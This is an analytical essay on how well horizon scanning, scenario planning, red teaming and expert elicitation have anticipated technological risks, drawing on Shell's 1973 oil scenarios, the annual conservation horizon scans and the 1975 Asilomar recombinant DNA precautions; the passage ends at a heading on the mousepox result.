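# Has horizon scanning found new technological risks in time? The record of scans, scenarios, red teams and expert judgement

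## How risks are searched for, and how a warning can be scored

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities that are still poorly recognised. Governments, companies and scientists use it to gain more time to act before a danger does harm. They often combine it with scenario planning, red teaming and expert elicitation. These three methods developed largely in the military and corporate planning of the Cold War and have since spread to conservation, public health, finance, computer security and AI. Each method has celebrated successes, but it is harder to establish how often it identifies a risk that nobody had yet recognised, and how long before the harm, and few people have tried. *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation using a weight of evidence* (Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues, 2016), a paper on scanning for the UK government,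 lists the lack of meaningful evaluation among the reasons why public agencies had struggled to use the results.

### What goes in and what comes out

A horizon scan starts with a large amount of material from scientific papers, news, patents, conference discussions and social media. People, sometimes with the help of software, discard most of it and debate the rest to produce a short list of issues to watch or act on. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020) reproduces the European Commission's definition, which allows a scan to be completely open or limited to one field.

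*Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of scanning, and the difference matters for judging the record. Exploratory scanning looks for new issues, starting from first signals such as an early paper on an unfamiliar technology. The yearly conservation scans, in which a panel of experts proposes, scores and discusses candidate issues, are exploratory. Issue-centred scanning follows known issues, looking for further signals that they are growing or fading. The European Food Safety Authority has run an issue-centred system since 2017. According to *Trouble on the horizon* (Hulme, 2024), its software looks for mentions of more than 1,000 plant pests in over 12,000 sources and 72 languages, and analysts then review the results. This may give very early notice that a listed pest has turned up somewhere new, but the software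 cannot search by name for a pest that nobody has listed.

In scenario planning, planners use trends, interviews and managers' assumptions to write several detailed, consistent accounts of possible futures, then test how the organisation and its plans would fare in each. A stress test is a numerical scenario exercise used to estimate whether an institution would survive a specified shock. The classic example of scenario planning is the oil company Shell, described below.

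In red teaming, a group attacks a system, plan or model to find its weaknesses, then reports how the target failed. The name comes from war games in which a red team played the enemy. In the US military exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side and, in simulation, sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and continued the exercise. Red teaming has roughly the same two types as scanning. A team can test for failures on a list, or it can look for kinds of failure nobody has listed, which is called open-ended red teaming.

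Expert elicitation collects judgements or probabilities from experts by a structured procedure. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* reports that in 1951 they asked seven experts how many 20-kiloton atom bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds of questionnaires, the answers ranged from 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The work stayed secret for about a decade, until *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the procedure openly.

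*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) lists three features that distinguish the Delphi method from a committee. Experts answer anonymously, so the person who talks most has no extra influence. Between rounds, the organisers give the experts a summary of the answers and ask those with outlying answers to justify them. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, so nobody has to pretend to agree.

Delphi feedback narrows the range of answers, but it is less clear that it makes them more accurate. Dalkey tested the method on almanac questions, which have known answers, and the median moved towards the truth more often than not. But in one experiment, 11 people who reconsidered their answers without feedback converged about as much as the 23 who received it, and were about as accurate. For long-range forecasts, Dalkey could report only that opinions converge. In *Delphi Assessment*, also published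 by RAND, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Agreement among experts is therefore only weak evidence that their answer is right, and it does not show whether they have found the right question.

### Shell, the oil shock and weak signals

Scenario planning reached Shell from RAND through Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist whose Hudson Institute wrote alternative futures for large companies. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson 2021), a history drawn from the scenario archives, dates Shell's first exercise to 1967, when the planners Ted Newland and Pierre Wack took part in one of Kahn's projects. At the time, Shell planned with a computer model that forecast six years ahead and, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers 2013), tended to get a lot wrong even within that span. Newland and a colleague sent their first oil-price scenarios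 to senior executives by mid-1971, and the first formal round of scenarios followed that November.

In October 1973 war broke out between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers cut output and embargoed some customers, and the price of oil rose sharply. Shell (2013) says in its own anniversary history that its decision-makers were mentally prepared because they had already imagined the worst.

Shell's scenario books support a more modest story. Jefferson, who became the company's chief economist in January 1974, reviewed them in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). In January 1971 the planners could apparently not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In January 1973, their most extreme scenario, "Energy Crisis", had the price rising to $6.15. In May 1973 they issued a 38-page paper on a single scenario, which they described as a threat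 to the industrialised world, and urged governments to attend to it. War broke out five months later. By Jefferson's account, the price rise that followed was in line with what he had expected; he had guessed $10 to $12.

The planners got the direction right. They also got the mechanism right, as the scenarios of 1971 and 1972 described a world in which producer governments chose to hold back output. They got the size wrong by roughly half, but still did better than most other forecasters. Madureira (2014) compared what European and American experts expected before the shock and found that they thought a reasonable price range for 1985 was $3 to $4.50 a barrel in 1971 money. The average after the decade's two oil shocks was about $10.

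Shell's use of its foresight was less impressive. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, later said the scenario work had led directly to the company's investments in coal and nuclear power. These included a half share in Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear reactor business, in 1973. By 1981 Shell had concluded that the reactor could not make money, and its partner bought out Shell's share.

Scenario planners would object to being scored this way. According to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, Wack aimed to change how managers saw the world and never set out to predict anything. Newland and Wack avoided probabilities on principle and asked only that a scenario be plausible. This position is coherent, but a scenario with no probability attached can hardly turn out wrong, so it can't earn much credit for turning out right. An outsider can still check whether the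 planners wrote the danger down beforehand.

The petroleum crisis also gave the field a lasting term, "weak signals". Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, noticed that when surprises had overtaken companies in earlier decades, commentators blamed a lack of modern forecasting and planning systems. Yet most of the firms caught by the petroleum crisis had such systems. Better systems of the same kind were therefore not the solution, and Ansoff proposed that firms learn to respond to weak signals instead. Garnett and colleagues define these as developments whose origin, meaning or implications are still ambiguous. Most of what a scanner picks up at that stage will be noise, and a signal is no longer weak once its meaning is clear.

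### A probability needs a question

If a warning is stated as a probability, anyone can score it once the outcome is known. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Hulme gives an example of a question that could be put to a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes: will foot-and-mouth disease establish itself in New Zealand's livestock by 31 December 2025? A forecaster who says 10% scores 0.01 if it does not and 0.81 if it does. Scores over many questions distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

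But somebody had to think of foot-and-mouth disease before anyone could give it the 10% probability. Dalkey's experts likewise gave private answers to what he called "prepared questions". Nobody can give a probability to a disease that nobody has thought of, so even the best-calibrated forecaster gets no score on it. Hulme says that expert scoring and prediction markets can both do well on specific known risks, but that both fail to identify unknown unknowns.

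An organiser can partly get round this by asking for the probability that some disease not on the list will arrive, and scoring the answer. That probability might help a government decide how much to spend on general precautions, but it doesn't show what to look for.

### Hits, misses and the missing list

"Nobody saw it coming" can describe different situations. A risk is unrecognised if, as far as anyone can tell, no one had described it at the time. It is specialist-only if some specialists had described it but the people who could act on it did not know. It is underrated if decision-makers knew of it but judged it too unlikely or too small. The oil shock fits the underrated category best. According to Andersson, a BP study had foreseen as early as 1967 that producers would restrict supply. Arab states tried an embargo that year, but it failed. Western governments knew that oil could be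 used as a weapon, but most thought it would not be very effective.

These three kinds of risk need different remedies. Asking specialists may be enough to find a specialist-only risk, and better probability estimates may correct the rating of an underrated one. Only a search that can generate new questions will find an unrecognised risk. The label "unrecognised" is provisional, because a single forgotten memo could show that someone had already recognised the risk.

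Once time has passed, a warning can be a hit (someone flagged the risk and it materialised) or a false alarm (someone flagged it and it did not). A risk that materialised without anyone flagging it is a miss. Two ratios follow:

sensitivity = hits / (hits + misses)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

A method's sensitivity is the share of real dangers it caught, and its precision is the share of its warnings that came true. Judging a method takes both measures, because a scanner can catch every danger by warning of everything, or avoid nearly all false alarms by warning only of near-certainties.

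A fourth outcome, the unscorable warning, makes precision uncertain. If New Zealand's officials tighten quarantine after a warning about foot-and-mouth and the disease stays away, often nobody can tell whether the warning was a false alarm or helped prevent an outbreak. Suppose a panel issues 20 warnings, of which 6 come true, 10 do not, and 4 are unscorable. Leaving out the 4 gives a precision of 6/16, or 38%. Counting them as false alarms gives 30%, and counting them as hits gives 50%.

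Sensitivity is harder to measure. The same panel has 6 hits. If it missed 6 other dangers, its sensitivity is 50%; if it missed 54, it is 10%. Finding the true figure requires a complete list of the dangers that materialised in the panel's field and period. Doctors who test a screening method can follow every patient and count those who fall ill, but nobody keeps such a register for technological risks. An evaluator who draws up a list afterwards will favour dramatic harms over slow ones and omit any that are still unnoticed. The length of the list also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the dangers, since "oil crisis" may count as one or five.

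Invasion biologists come closer than most to having a register, because they record when alien species establish themselves. Hulme reports that more than half of the alien species recorded since 1950 had no earlier record of establishing in another region. Experts who draw up alert lists generally start from databases of species already known to be invasive, so even a perfect list of this kind would have included fewer than half of the new species.

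### How a record can flatter

It is safest to count only warnings that were written down and dated at the time, because hindsight makes clues look clearer than they were and can also affect memory. Garnett and colleagues give the example of smog. High levels of nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds are now easy to connect with photochemical pollution, but at the time nobody had assembled the evidence in a form that would have let a policymaker anticipate the harm. Jefferson says he gave Shell's chairman a guess of $10 to $12, and he may well be right, but the evidence he offers is his own recollection some fifty years later. Wack claimed in the 1980s that the "Rapids" scenarios of 1972 had let Shell foresee the price rise. Andersson dates the start of that work to 1971, but Jefferson finds the term introduced in a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo.

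Vagueness is a separate problem that dated documents don't solve. Shell issued six scenarios in January 1973, and the planners expected a break in oil prices or supply before 1980 in three of them. With a spread that wide, at least one scenario was likely to resemble whatever happened next. A warning deserves more credit the more outcomes it rules out. The $6.15 figure is so useful because it is specific enough to check, and it was too low.

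People also tend to remember only the warner who was right. Madureira closes with a tribute to three men who guessed what was coming: Wack, Newland and the American official James Akins. They may deserve it, but according to Jefferson, in 1974 Wack and Newland also took seriously a hopeful scenario called "A New Belle Epoque", which most of their colleagues found unrealistic. Few people now cite Shell's "Carter Miracle" scenario of 1977, in which the American president's moral leadership restores confidence. A fair test takes a whole set of forecasts, chosen before anyone looks at the results. Kreling did this in *Should we trust the oracle?*, going back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their predictions, and found that the forecasts had been over-optimistic. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) similarly reviews forecasts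 from a 1967 book that Kahn co-wrote.

The useful questions about any case are who first saw the risk, by what method, with what lead time, and what people then did. Lead time is the interval between the first documented warning and the harm or its general recognition, and it depends heavily on what counts as a warning. For the oil shock, it is about six years if BP's general worry about supply in 1967 counts, nine months if the warning must put a number on a price crisis, and five months if it must be an urgent appeal to governments.

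## The conservation horizon scans of 2009 to 2026

In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in the State of the Union address, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, thought the field might have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking. The first annual scan followed in 2009. Sutherland, Clout and colleagues (2010) wrote in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* that scanning aims to find issues early enough for research to inform policy.

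These scans are useful for judging the method because the organisers publish a dated list every year and have gone back to check some of the lists. The 2026 scan was the seventeenth, and at 15 issues a year the lists now hold about 255. The scans are also cheap. After the tenth, Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at £9,000 and said they often spent less, though that figure almost certainly doesn't include the working time of two dozen experts.

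### From 96 submissions to 15 issues

Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe their procedure in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years, ideally ones that were largely unknown. They drew on their own research and canvassed about 700 other people by email, on social media and in conversation.

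This produced 96 submissions. The organisers set aside six about shifts in funding that were already happening and widely discussed, and merged some duplicates, which left 88. Each participant scored all 88 in private, from 1 to 1000, for novelty and potential impact. Participants may use such a scale differently, so the organisers converted the scores into ranks. They also sent out the list in three orders, because people tire towards the end of a long list.

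Three of the leading issues then failed a novelty check because more than 55% of participants had heard of them. Participants could argue for keeping one of these or for restoring an issue with a low rank, and they did so once. After a few other changes, 35 issues remained, and each participant researched four or five that other people had submitted. At a workshop in September 2025, the panel discussed each issue and then scored it again. The 15 issues with the best median ranks became the published list.

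One of the 15 was the plastic fibre-optic cable that drones trail behind them in the war in Ukraine. Each drone typically leaves 5 to 20 km of it on the ground, where it can kill birds and mammals. Another was the farmland that the world might no longer need if appetite-suppressing drugs change what people eat. The list also included mirror biomolecules, which are mirror-image versions of molecules such as proteins. Participants had used generative AI to prepare two of the submissions. The panel examined these more strictly, and neither reached the final 15.

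The 55% rule measures how new an issue is to the panel, not whether anyone had already recognised the risk. Usually someone had, since participants find their issues in papers and through colleagues. The scans therefore mostly pick up risks that only specialists know about and pass them on to a wider group. But Wintle and colleagues report that participants drift towards well-known topics unless the chair is firm.

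The organisers adopted the median to reduce bias, and it stops one enthusiast from pushing an issue onto the list. But it also works against any issue that only a minority understands. If 12 of the 26 participants rank an issue first and the other 14 rank it 60th, its median rank is 60. The discussion gives the 12 a chance to persuade the others, and the rescue option helps a little. This could still be a weakness for technological risks, because Sutherland and Ockendon say they have struggled to find participants with a good grasp of the range of new technologies.

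### What became of the 2009 list

A decade after the first scan, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed each of its 15 issues in *Ten years on*. They also counted how often scientific papers and news media had mentioned each issue before and after the scan, and scored its change in importance in a Delphi-style exercise. They judged that five issues had developed widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. The five with widespread effects included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat, and the use of mobile phones and similar devices to collect environmental data. Changes in denitrifying bacteria, microbes that turn nitrates into nitrogen gas, were among the issues that had not grown.

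The panel's precision was 5/15 (33%) if only the five count as hits, and 11/15 (73%) if moderate effects count too. Both figures are respectable for a list that deliberately excludes widely known issues, but neither quite supports Sutherland and Ockendon's summary that "almost all" the issues had increased in importance.

Even these figures may be generous. Eight of the nine people who wrote the review had been authors of the original scan, so the panel was largely judging its own work. Counts of papers and news stories are less open to this problem, but they measure attention, which grows for most scientific topics as the literature grows. The scans also cover opportunities as well as threats. Of the three successes named in the review's summary, only microplastics are plainly a danger, since synthetic meat and mobile sensing may both help conservation. The panel's precision for dangers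 alone could be higher or lower than 33%.

It would also help to know how often obscure issues grow without a panel choosing them, and the rejected submissions offer a comparison. In the 2026 scan, 20 issues reached the workshop but did not make the list. If those 20 grow as often as the 15 chosen, the last round of discussion and scoring will not have improved the selection.

A survey of 12 global conservation organisations gives better evidence that the panel was early. Researchers asked them in 2010 about the topics on the first list and repeated the survey in 2018. Wintle and colleagues report that 77% had not heard of microplastics in 2010, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of using mobile sensing. (These percentages fit 10, 7 and 4 replies out of 13 better than any counts out of 12.) By 2018 awareness of every topic had risen.

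On those numbers, about three respondents had already heard of microplastics, so the risk was known only to specialists when the panel listed it. Two surveys eight years apart can't show when the others found out, so the panel's lead over them may have been anything from a few months to most of a decade, and a dozen organisations is a small sample. The result is still impressive, and is probably the best single piece of evidence that the scans can find something before the people who need to know about it do.

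### The missing audit

This evidence doesn't show what share of important issues the scans caught, because nobody has counted the ones they missed. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that this work still needs to be done.

A related exercise shows how awkward such a count would be. In *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, Seymour, Tolley and colleagues (2026) follow a similar procedure with 14 participants and assign two "cynics" to criticise each shortlisted issue. They acknowledge that their 2020 scan flagged diseases that pass from animals to people but not what a pandemic would do to conservation. This would probably count as a hit in a simple tally, but more likely as a miss if the test were whether conservation bodies had any warning of what was coming.

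An audit could start with the submissions that the 2009 panel rejected, which would show any dangers that participants raised and the panel dropped. Finding dangers that nobody submitted would take a separate list of the decade's main developments, drawn up by people who had not looked at the scans. That list would be a matter of judgement, as is the score for the 15 issues. The audit would also help the organisers see whether they need a better way of choosing among submissions or different people to make them.

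Misses are easier to count in health scanning, because regulators keep a nearly complete list of new drugs. A company needs a licence to sell a new drug, so an evaluator can check which drugs reached the market without being flagged by the scanners. In the UK, a scanning centre at the University of Birmingham gave early notice of new treatments to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on what to use. The reported sensitivity of UK health scanning is about 0.92, or 92 caught for every 8 missed.

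The reported false positive rate of 60% is ambiguous, because people use the term for two different quantities. In medical testing it normally means the share of unimportant cases that set off an alarm. Some writers use it instead for the share of alarms that were false, which is one minus precision. Suppose the scanners flag 92 of 100 important drugs. If 60% of all their alarms were false, they also raised 138 false ones, and their precision was 40%. If they flagged 60% of the unimportant drugs, their precision depends on how many of those there were. With 1,000 unimportant drugs, there would be 600 false alarms and a precision of about 13%. Without knowing which meaning applies, we can't compare the 60% directly with conservation's 33% or 73%.

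A sensitivity of 0.92 is weak evidence of how well anyone can find unrecognised risks, because new drugs spend years in trials before they reach patients and a scanner knows where to look for them. Over longer periods, health forecasting has the same gap as conservation. In *Past speculations of future health technologies*, Doos, Packer and colleagues collected 685 technologies that 15 forecasting studies had predicted between 1986 and 2010, on average about 12 years ahead. They classified the predictions by type, purpose and disease, but left it to later research to check how many had come true.

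### Later look-backs

Since the review of the first list, Sutherland's group has published shorter retrospectives, which are less informative because they leave issues out. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues describe their retrospective as a summary of the issues from 2015 that they had "correctly identified as increasing in impact". The paper's highlights include the claim that many of the issues in these scans do increase in importance, but that conclusion can't be drawn from issues chosen because they had increased. They do, however, also mention two broad issues whose effects are hard to determine, and concede that algae are still far from replacing palm oil.

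Their most striking success is the electric car, whose adoption they say "far exceeded projections". In 2015 the projection was that 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020. They compare this with electric cars' share of sales, which was about 5% in 2020 and 14% in 2022. But the share of cars sold in one year is different from the share of cars on the road. If roughly one car in fifteen is new each year, a 5% share of sales adds only a third of a percentage point to the share on the road. Sales had been lower in earlier years, so electric cars probably made up less than 2% of all cars in 2020. If the projection did refer to cars on the road, it was too high. The panel was right that electric cars would spread, but this comparison does not show that they spread faster than expected.

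The retrospective in the 2026 scan covers six of the 15 issues from 2016 and gives no reason for choosing them. WILDLABS's *Report outlines 2016's most pressing conservation issues* (2016), an article on a website for people who work on conservation technology, lists all 15. The nine omitted issues include electric pulse trawling, power from the mixing of fresh and salt water, artificial glaciers, and the use of managed bees to carry pesticides to flowers. Cheaper energy storage is also among the nine, and batteries have plainly spread, so the omitted issues were not all failures. Without the outcomes of all 15 issues, nobody can calculate the precision of the 2016 scan as they can for 2009.

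Artificial superintelligence is one of the six, and the 2026 paper's highlights single it out as an issue that has developed rapidly. The panel wrote about it cautiously at the time. In *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016*, Sutherland, Broad and colleagues noted that some experts expected computers to surpass humans in various cognitive domains by 2050. They mentioned calls to build human values into such systems and said it was unclear whether anyone in that debate was considering the environment. They concluded that superintelligence could have "substantial and currently unanticipated effects" on biodiversity and conservation.

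The panel deserves some credit for bringing AI to conservationists' attention in January 2016 and for asking a good question about the environment. Its date of 2050 was, if anything, too cautious, since AI systems already outperform people in several cognitive domains. The panel brought over a risk that was already known in another field, as the experts and the calls for regulation show. Its forecast of unanticipated effects is weak because any effect would fit it.

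Ten years later, the retrospective discusses more ordinary uses of AI. Conservationists now use it to identify species and to process images and recordings, and Sutherland and colleagues worry that money will go to large organisations that can work remotely, at the expense of local knowledge and field skills. The 2016 item does not mention these worries. It treats automated identification as something that already existed, citing software that recognised butterfly species with 98% accuracy, and mentions energy only as something that intelligent systems could help to save in buildings. The panel therefore identified the right technology but missed one of its most direct environmental effects, the large demand for energy and water that the 2026 scan describes in its entry on new computer chips.

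### Preparedness as a defence

Defenders of the scans, like Shell's scenario planners, can object to this kind of scoring. The environmental news site Mongabay writes in its account of the 2026 scan that the method is meant to improve preparedness rather than accuracy. The organisers argue more carefully in the 2025 scan that scanning gives people a chance to manage a problem before it grows, so they expect some issues to develop differently from what the panel anticipated.

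This is a good reason not to worry much about false alarms. Reading a few papers in response to a warning takes very little effort, and one useful tip in many years could justify a scan's £9,000 budget, so even a precision of 33% may be higher than necessary.

The defence does not apply to misses, however, because a list cannot help anyone prepare for a danger that is not on it. If the aim is preparedness, sensitivity is the more important of the two measures, yet nobody has tried to estimate it. The defence also depends on whether people in fact prepared sooner than they would have without the scan.

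Arctic fishing looks like the best example. In the 2016 scan, the panel warned that melting sea ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents this for at least 16 years. The harm has not happened, so the warning cannot be scored. But governments had begun to prepare before the scan came out. The five coastal states signed a declaration against such fishing in July 2015, two months before the panel met, and the panel mentioned the declaration in its text. The scan may have helped keep up pressure for a binding agreement, but the retrospective contains no evidence that it did.

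Microplastics are a more promising case, because so few organisations had heard of them. Wintle and colleagues report that organisations' involvement grew most in microplastics and mobile sensing between the two surveys. Fauna & Flora International, a conservation charity, said in the article that WILDLABS republished that it had responded to earlier scans, and mentioned its work on both topics. It also said that the scans "often complement" work it was already involved in, which leaves open whether they prompted any of it. The charity was also close to the scans, as one of its staff was on the 2016 panel. Microplastics became widely known outside conservation, and these organisations would probably have taken them up eventually. Finding out whether the list made them act sooner would require comparing them with similar organisations that had not seen it.

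Wintle and colleagues say that the annual lists have informed planning at the Natural Environment Research Council, a British research funder that also paid for much of the early scanning, but that nobody has yet tested how effective horizon scanning is at changing policy or research. Testing this is difficult partly because officials draw on many sources and seldom record which one influenced them.

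Researchers can trace a scan's influence when the people who scan work closely with the people who decide. Wintle and colleagues describe the International Biosecurity Intelligence System, which searches online for signs of animal and plant disease and has guided Australian policy since 2006. It picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. The Australian government then required all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival. The signal, the analysis and the decision are all on record, but the virus was already known and its name was already one of the system's search terms.

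## Recombinant DNA in 1975 and the mousepox result of 2001

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and they noticed its possible dangers without any formal scan. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, took a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. As Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, she told the class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, wanted the experiment stopped at once. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread cancer-causing genes among people.

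Pollack telephoned Berg on 28 June. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). (Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main American funder of this research, when it wrote the rules described below.) Berg saw no real danger at first, but he could not say for certain that his staff were safe, and he suspended the work that winter.

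Berg's group had joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube in October 1971, though nobody put the result into a living cell. It was the first molecule to combine DNA from two unrelated species, and Pollack had given his warning about four months before it existed. Neither history names anyone who had raised the possibility of this accident earlier. Mertz had heard a teacher at MIT discuss the eugenic and military uses of genetic engineering, but she had not seriously considered that a cancer gene might get loose in the gut. Pollack therefore has a good claim to have found an unrecognised risk. His work with animal viruses helped. Many of the people moving into the field were biochemists, who tended to treat viruses as chemical reagents, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

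In January 1973 Berg held a first, smaller meeting on the safety of tumour-virus research at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Around then he also had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them tested positive, so the virus was already getting from the bench into people, although nobody reported any illness.

That June the biochemist Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids that he and Stanley Cohen had spliced together two plasmids and that *E. coli* had copied the result. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and these carried genes for antibiotic resistance. Some participants were alarmed at how easy it was. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for an expert panel, and the Academy turned to Berg. He told Time's *Doomsday* that he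 was "really shocked" to learn that some scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

The panel published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Boyer, Cohen, James Watson and seven others asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They said their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine, every laboratory observed the pause.

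### Matching containment to an estimated hazard

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions in proportion to the danger. But nobody had measured the danger, and Watson heckled a speaker on this point. The participants decided to estimate the risks by judgement, start with more protection than might prove necessary, and revise the levels as evidence came in (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*).

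They defined four levels of risk. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature counted as minimal risk and required only the habits of a good clinical laboratory, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. For low-risk work, scientists were also barred from sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. For moderate risk, which covered most work with animal viruses and with DNA from warm-blooded animals, they had to wear gloves, use safety cabinets and keep the room at negative pressure so that air flowed inwards. High-risk work required air locks, showers on leaving and treatment of the exhaust air.

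The participants put even more weight on biological barriers. A spill matters much less if the host bacterium cannot survive outside the laboratory and its plasmid cannot move to another host. Berg and colleagues expected such strains to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", but they wanted scientists to test the strains rigorously first. They also kept a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

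The NIH turned this scheme into guidelines in 1976, with four grades of physical containment and three of biological containment. The middle biological grade required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold funding from anyone who broke the rules, but Yi notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco did so during the race to clone the insulin gene. The NIH then loosened the guidelines in stages. By 2004 they exempted essentially all recombinant DNA experiments except those on human pathogens and restricted animal and plant pathogens, according to the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*.

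### Three ways to score the warning

The feared accidents did not happen. The National Academies knew of no reported case of disease caused by a recombinant microbe, even though laboratories and drug manufacturers had used such microbes for decades.

Watson had signed the 1974 letter but concluded that it had been a false alarm. According to the history magazine Distillations, he later called the pause "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". The pause lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments, but Fredrickson describes the half a decade of public argument that followed, with hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. Mertz lost more than most, since she gave up an experiment that might have made her the first person to clone a gene.

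Berg defended the pause as prudent and, according to the National Library of Medicine, thought that the technology's eventual success may have owed much to early caution. Two microbiologists, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the fears appear to have been "greatly overstated", but also that the episode was a "remarkable success story". Both judgements can be right, because a precaution can be sensible on the evidence available even if the feared event was never going to happen. Neither Berg nor Watson was a neutral judge, since Berg was defending his own decision and Watson had wanted to get on with his experiments.

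The 1975 warning about recombinant DNA could also be impossible to score, because the precautions may have prevented any accidents. The National Library of Medicine's history comes closest to this view, crediting the guidelines with avoiding potential problems. But it also says that experience showed the dangers to be minimal, which would mean the guidelines had little to prevent.

The NIH later relaxed its rules in steps, in effect running a test that few warnings ever get, and the result helps to settle this in part. If containment had been holding back a serious hazard, accidents should have appeared as the NIH removed controls and far more people took up the work. None did, so the warning about ordinary gene cloning was most likely a false alarm. The evidence is better for infections than for cancer, Pollack's original fear, because a slight rise in cancer would be hard to trace to a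 laboratory. Controls on experiments with dangerous pathogens largely stayed in place, so that part of the warning still can't be judged.

### What the organisers left out

The 1975 meeting dealt with accidents. Many participants were also worried about biological warfare, according to *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025), a summary of an anniversary article by Matthew Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering. The organisers thought the subject would provoke an overreaction and excluded it. They argued that the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty banning such weapons, already covered it.

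The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but was secretly building a weapons programme. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. By the early 1990s, according to the National Academies, the programme employed more than 60,000 people. People at the meeting had thought of this danger but agreed to discuss other things, so the omission was not a failure of imagination.

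The meeting also did not address money. Weeks beforehand, Berg discovered that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the basic technique, which eventually earned about $255 million. He kept quiet because the news would have made the scientists' self-regulation look self-serving.

Accounts differ on why the organisers kept the agenda narrow. One of the four non-scientists at the meeting, who brought many of its leaders back 25 years later, writes in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that the consensus was that it had succeeded only because the organisers confined it to safety. The historian Susan Wright is less charitable. In an email that the campaign group Biosafety Now quotes in *spineless again*, she argues that the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision to have the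 NIH run voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. The two accounts could both be true, because dropping the hardest questions would have made it easier both to reach agreement in four days and to avoid outside regulation.

The anniversary meeting in February 2025 had a much broader agenda. Cobb reports that 300 people from six continents discussed biological weapons, AI, synthetic cells, mirror-image life and public control of biotechnology, among other things. They could not agree on a common position, so they published 27 separate statements, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of those present. Despite the breadth of the agenda, nobody debated gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Participants also said little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous to study them,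 although the organisers had explicitly proposed that topic.

### The mousepox result

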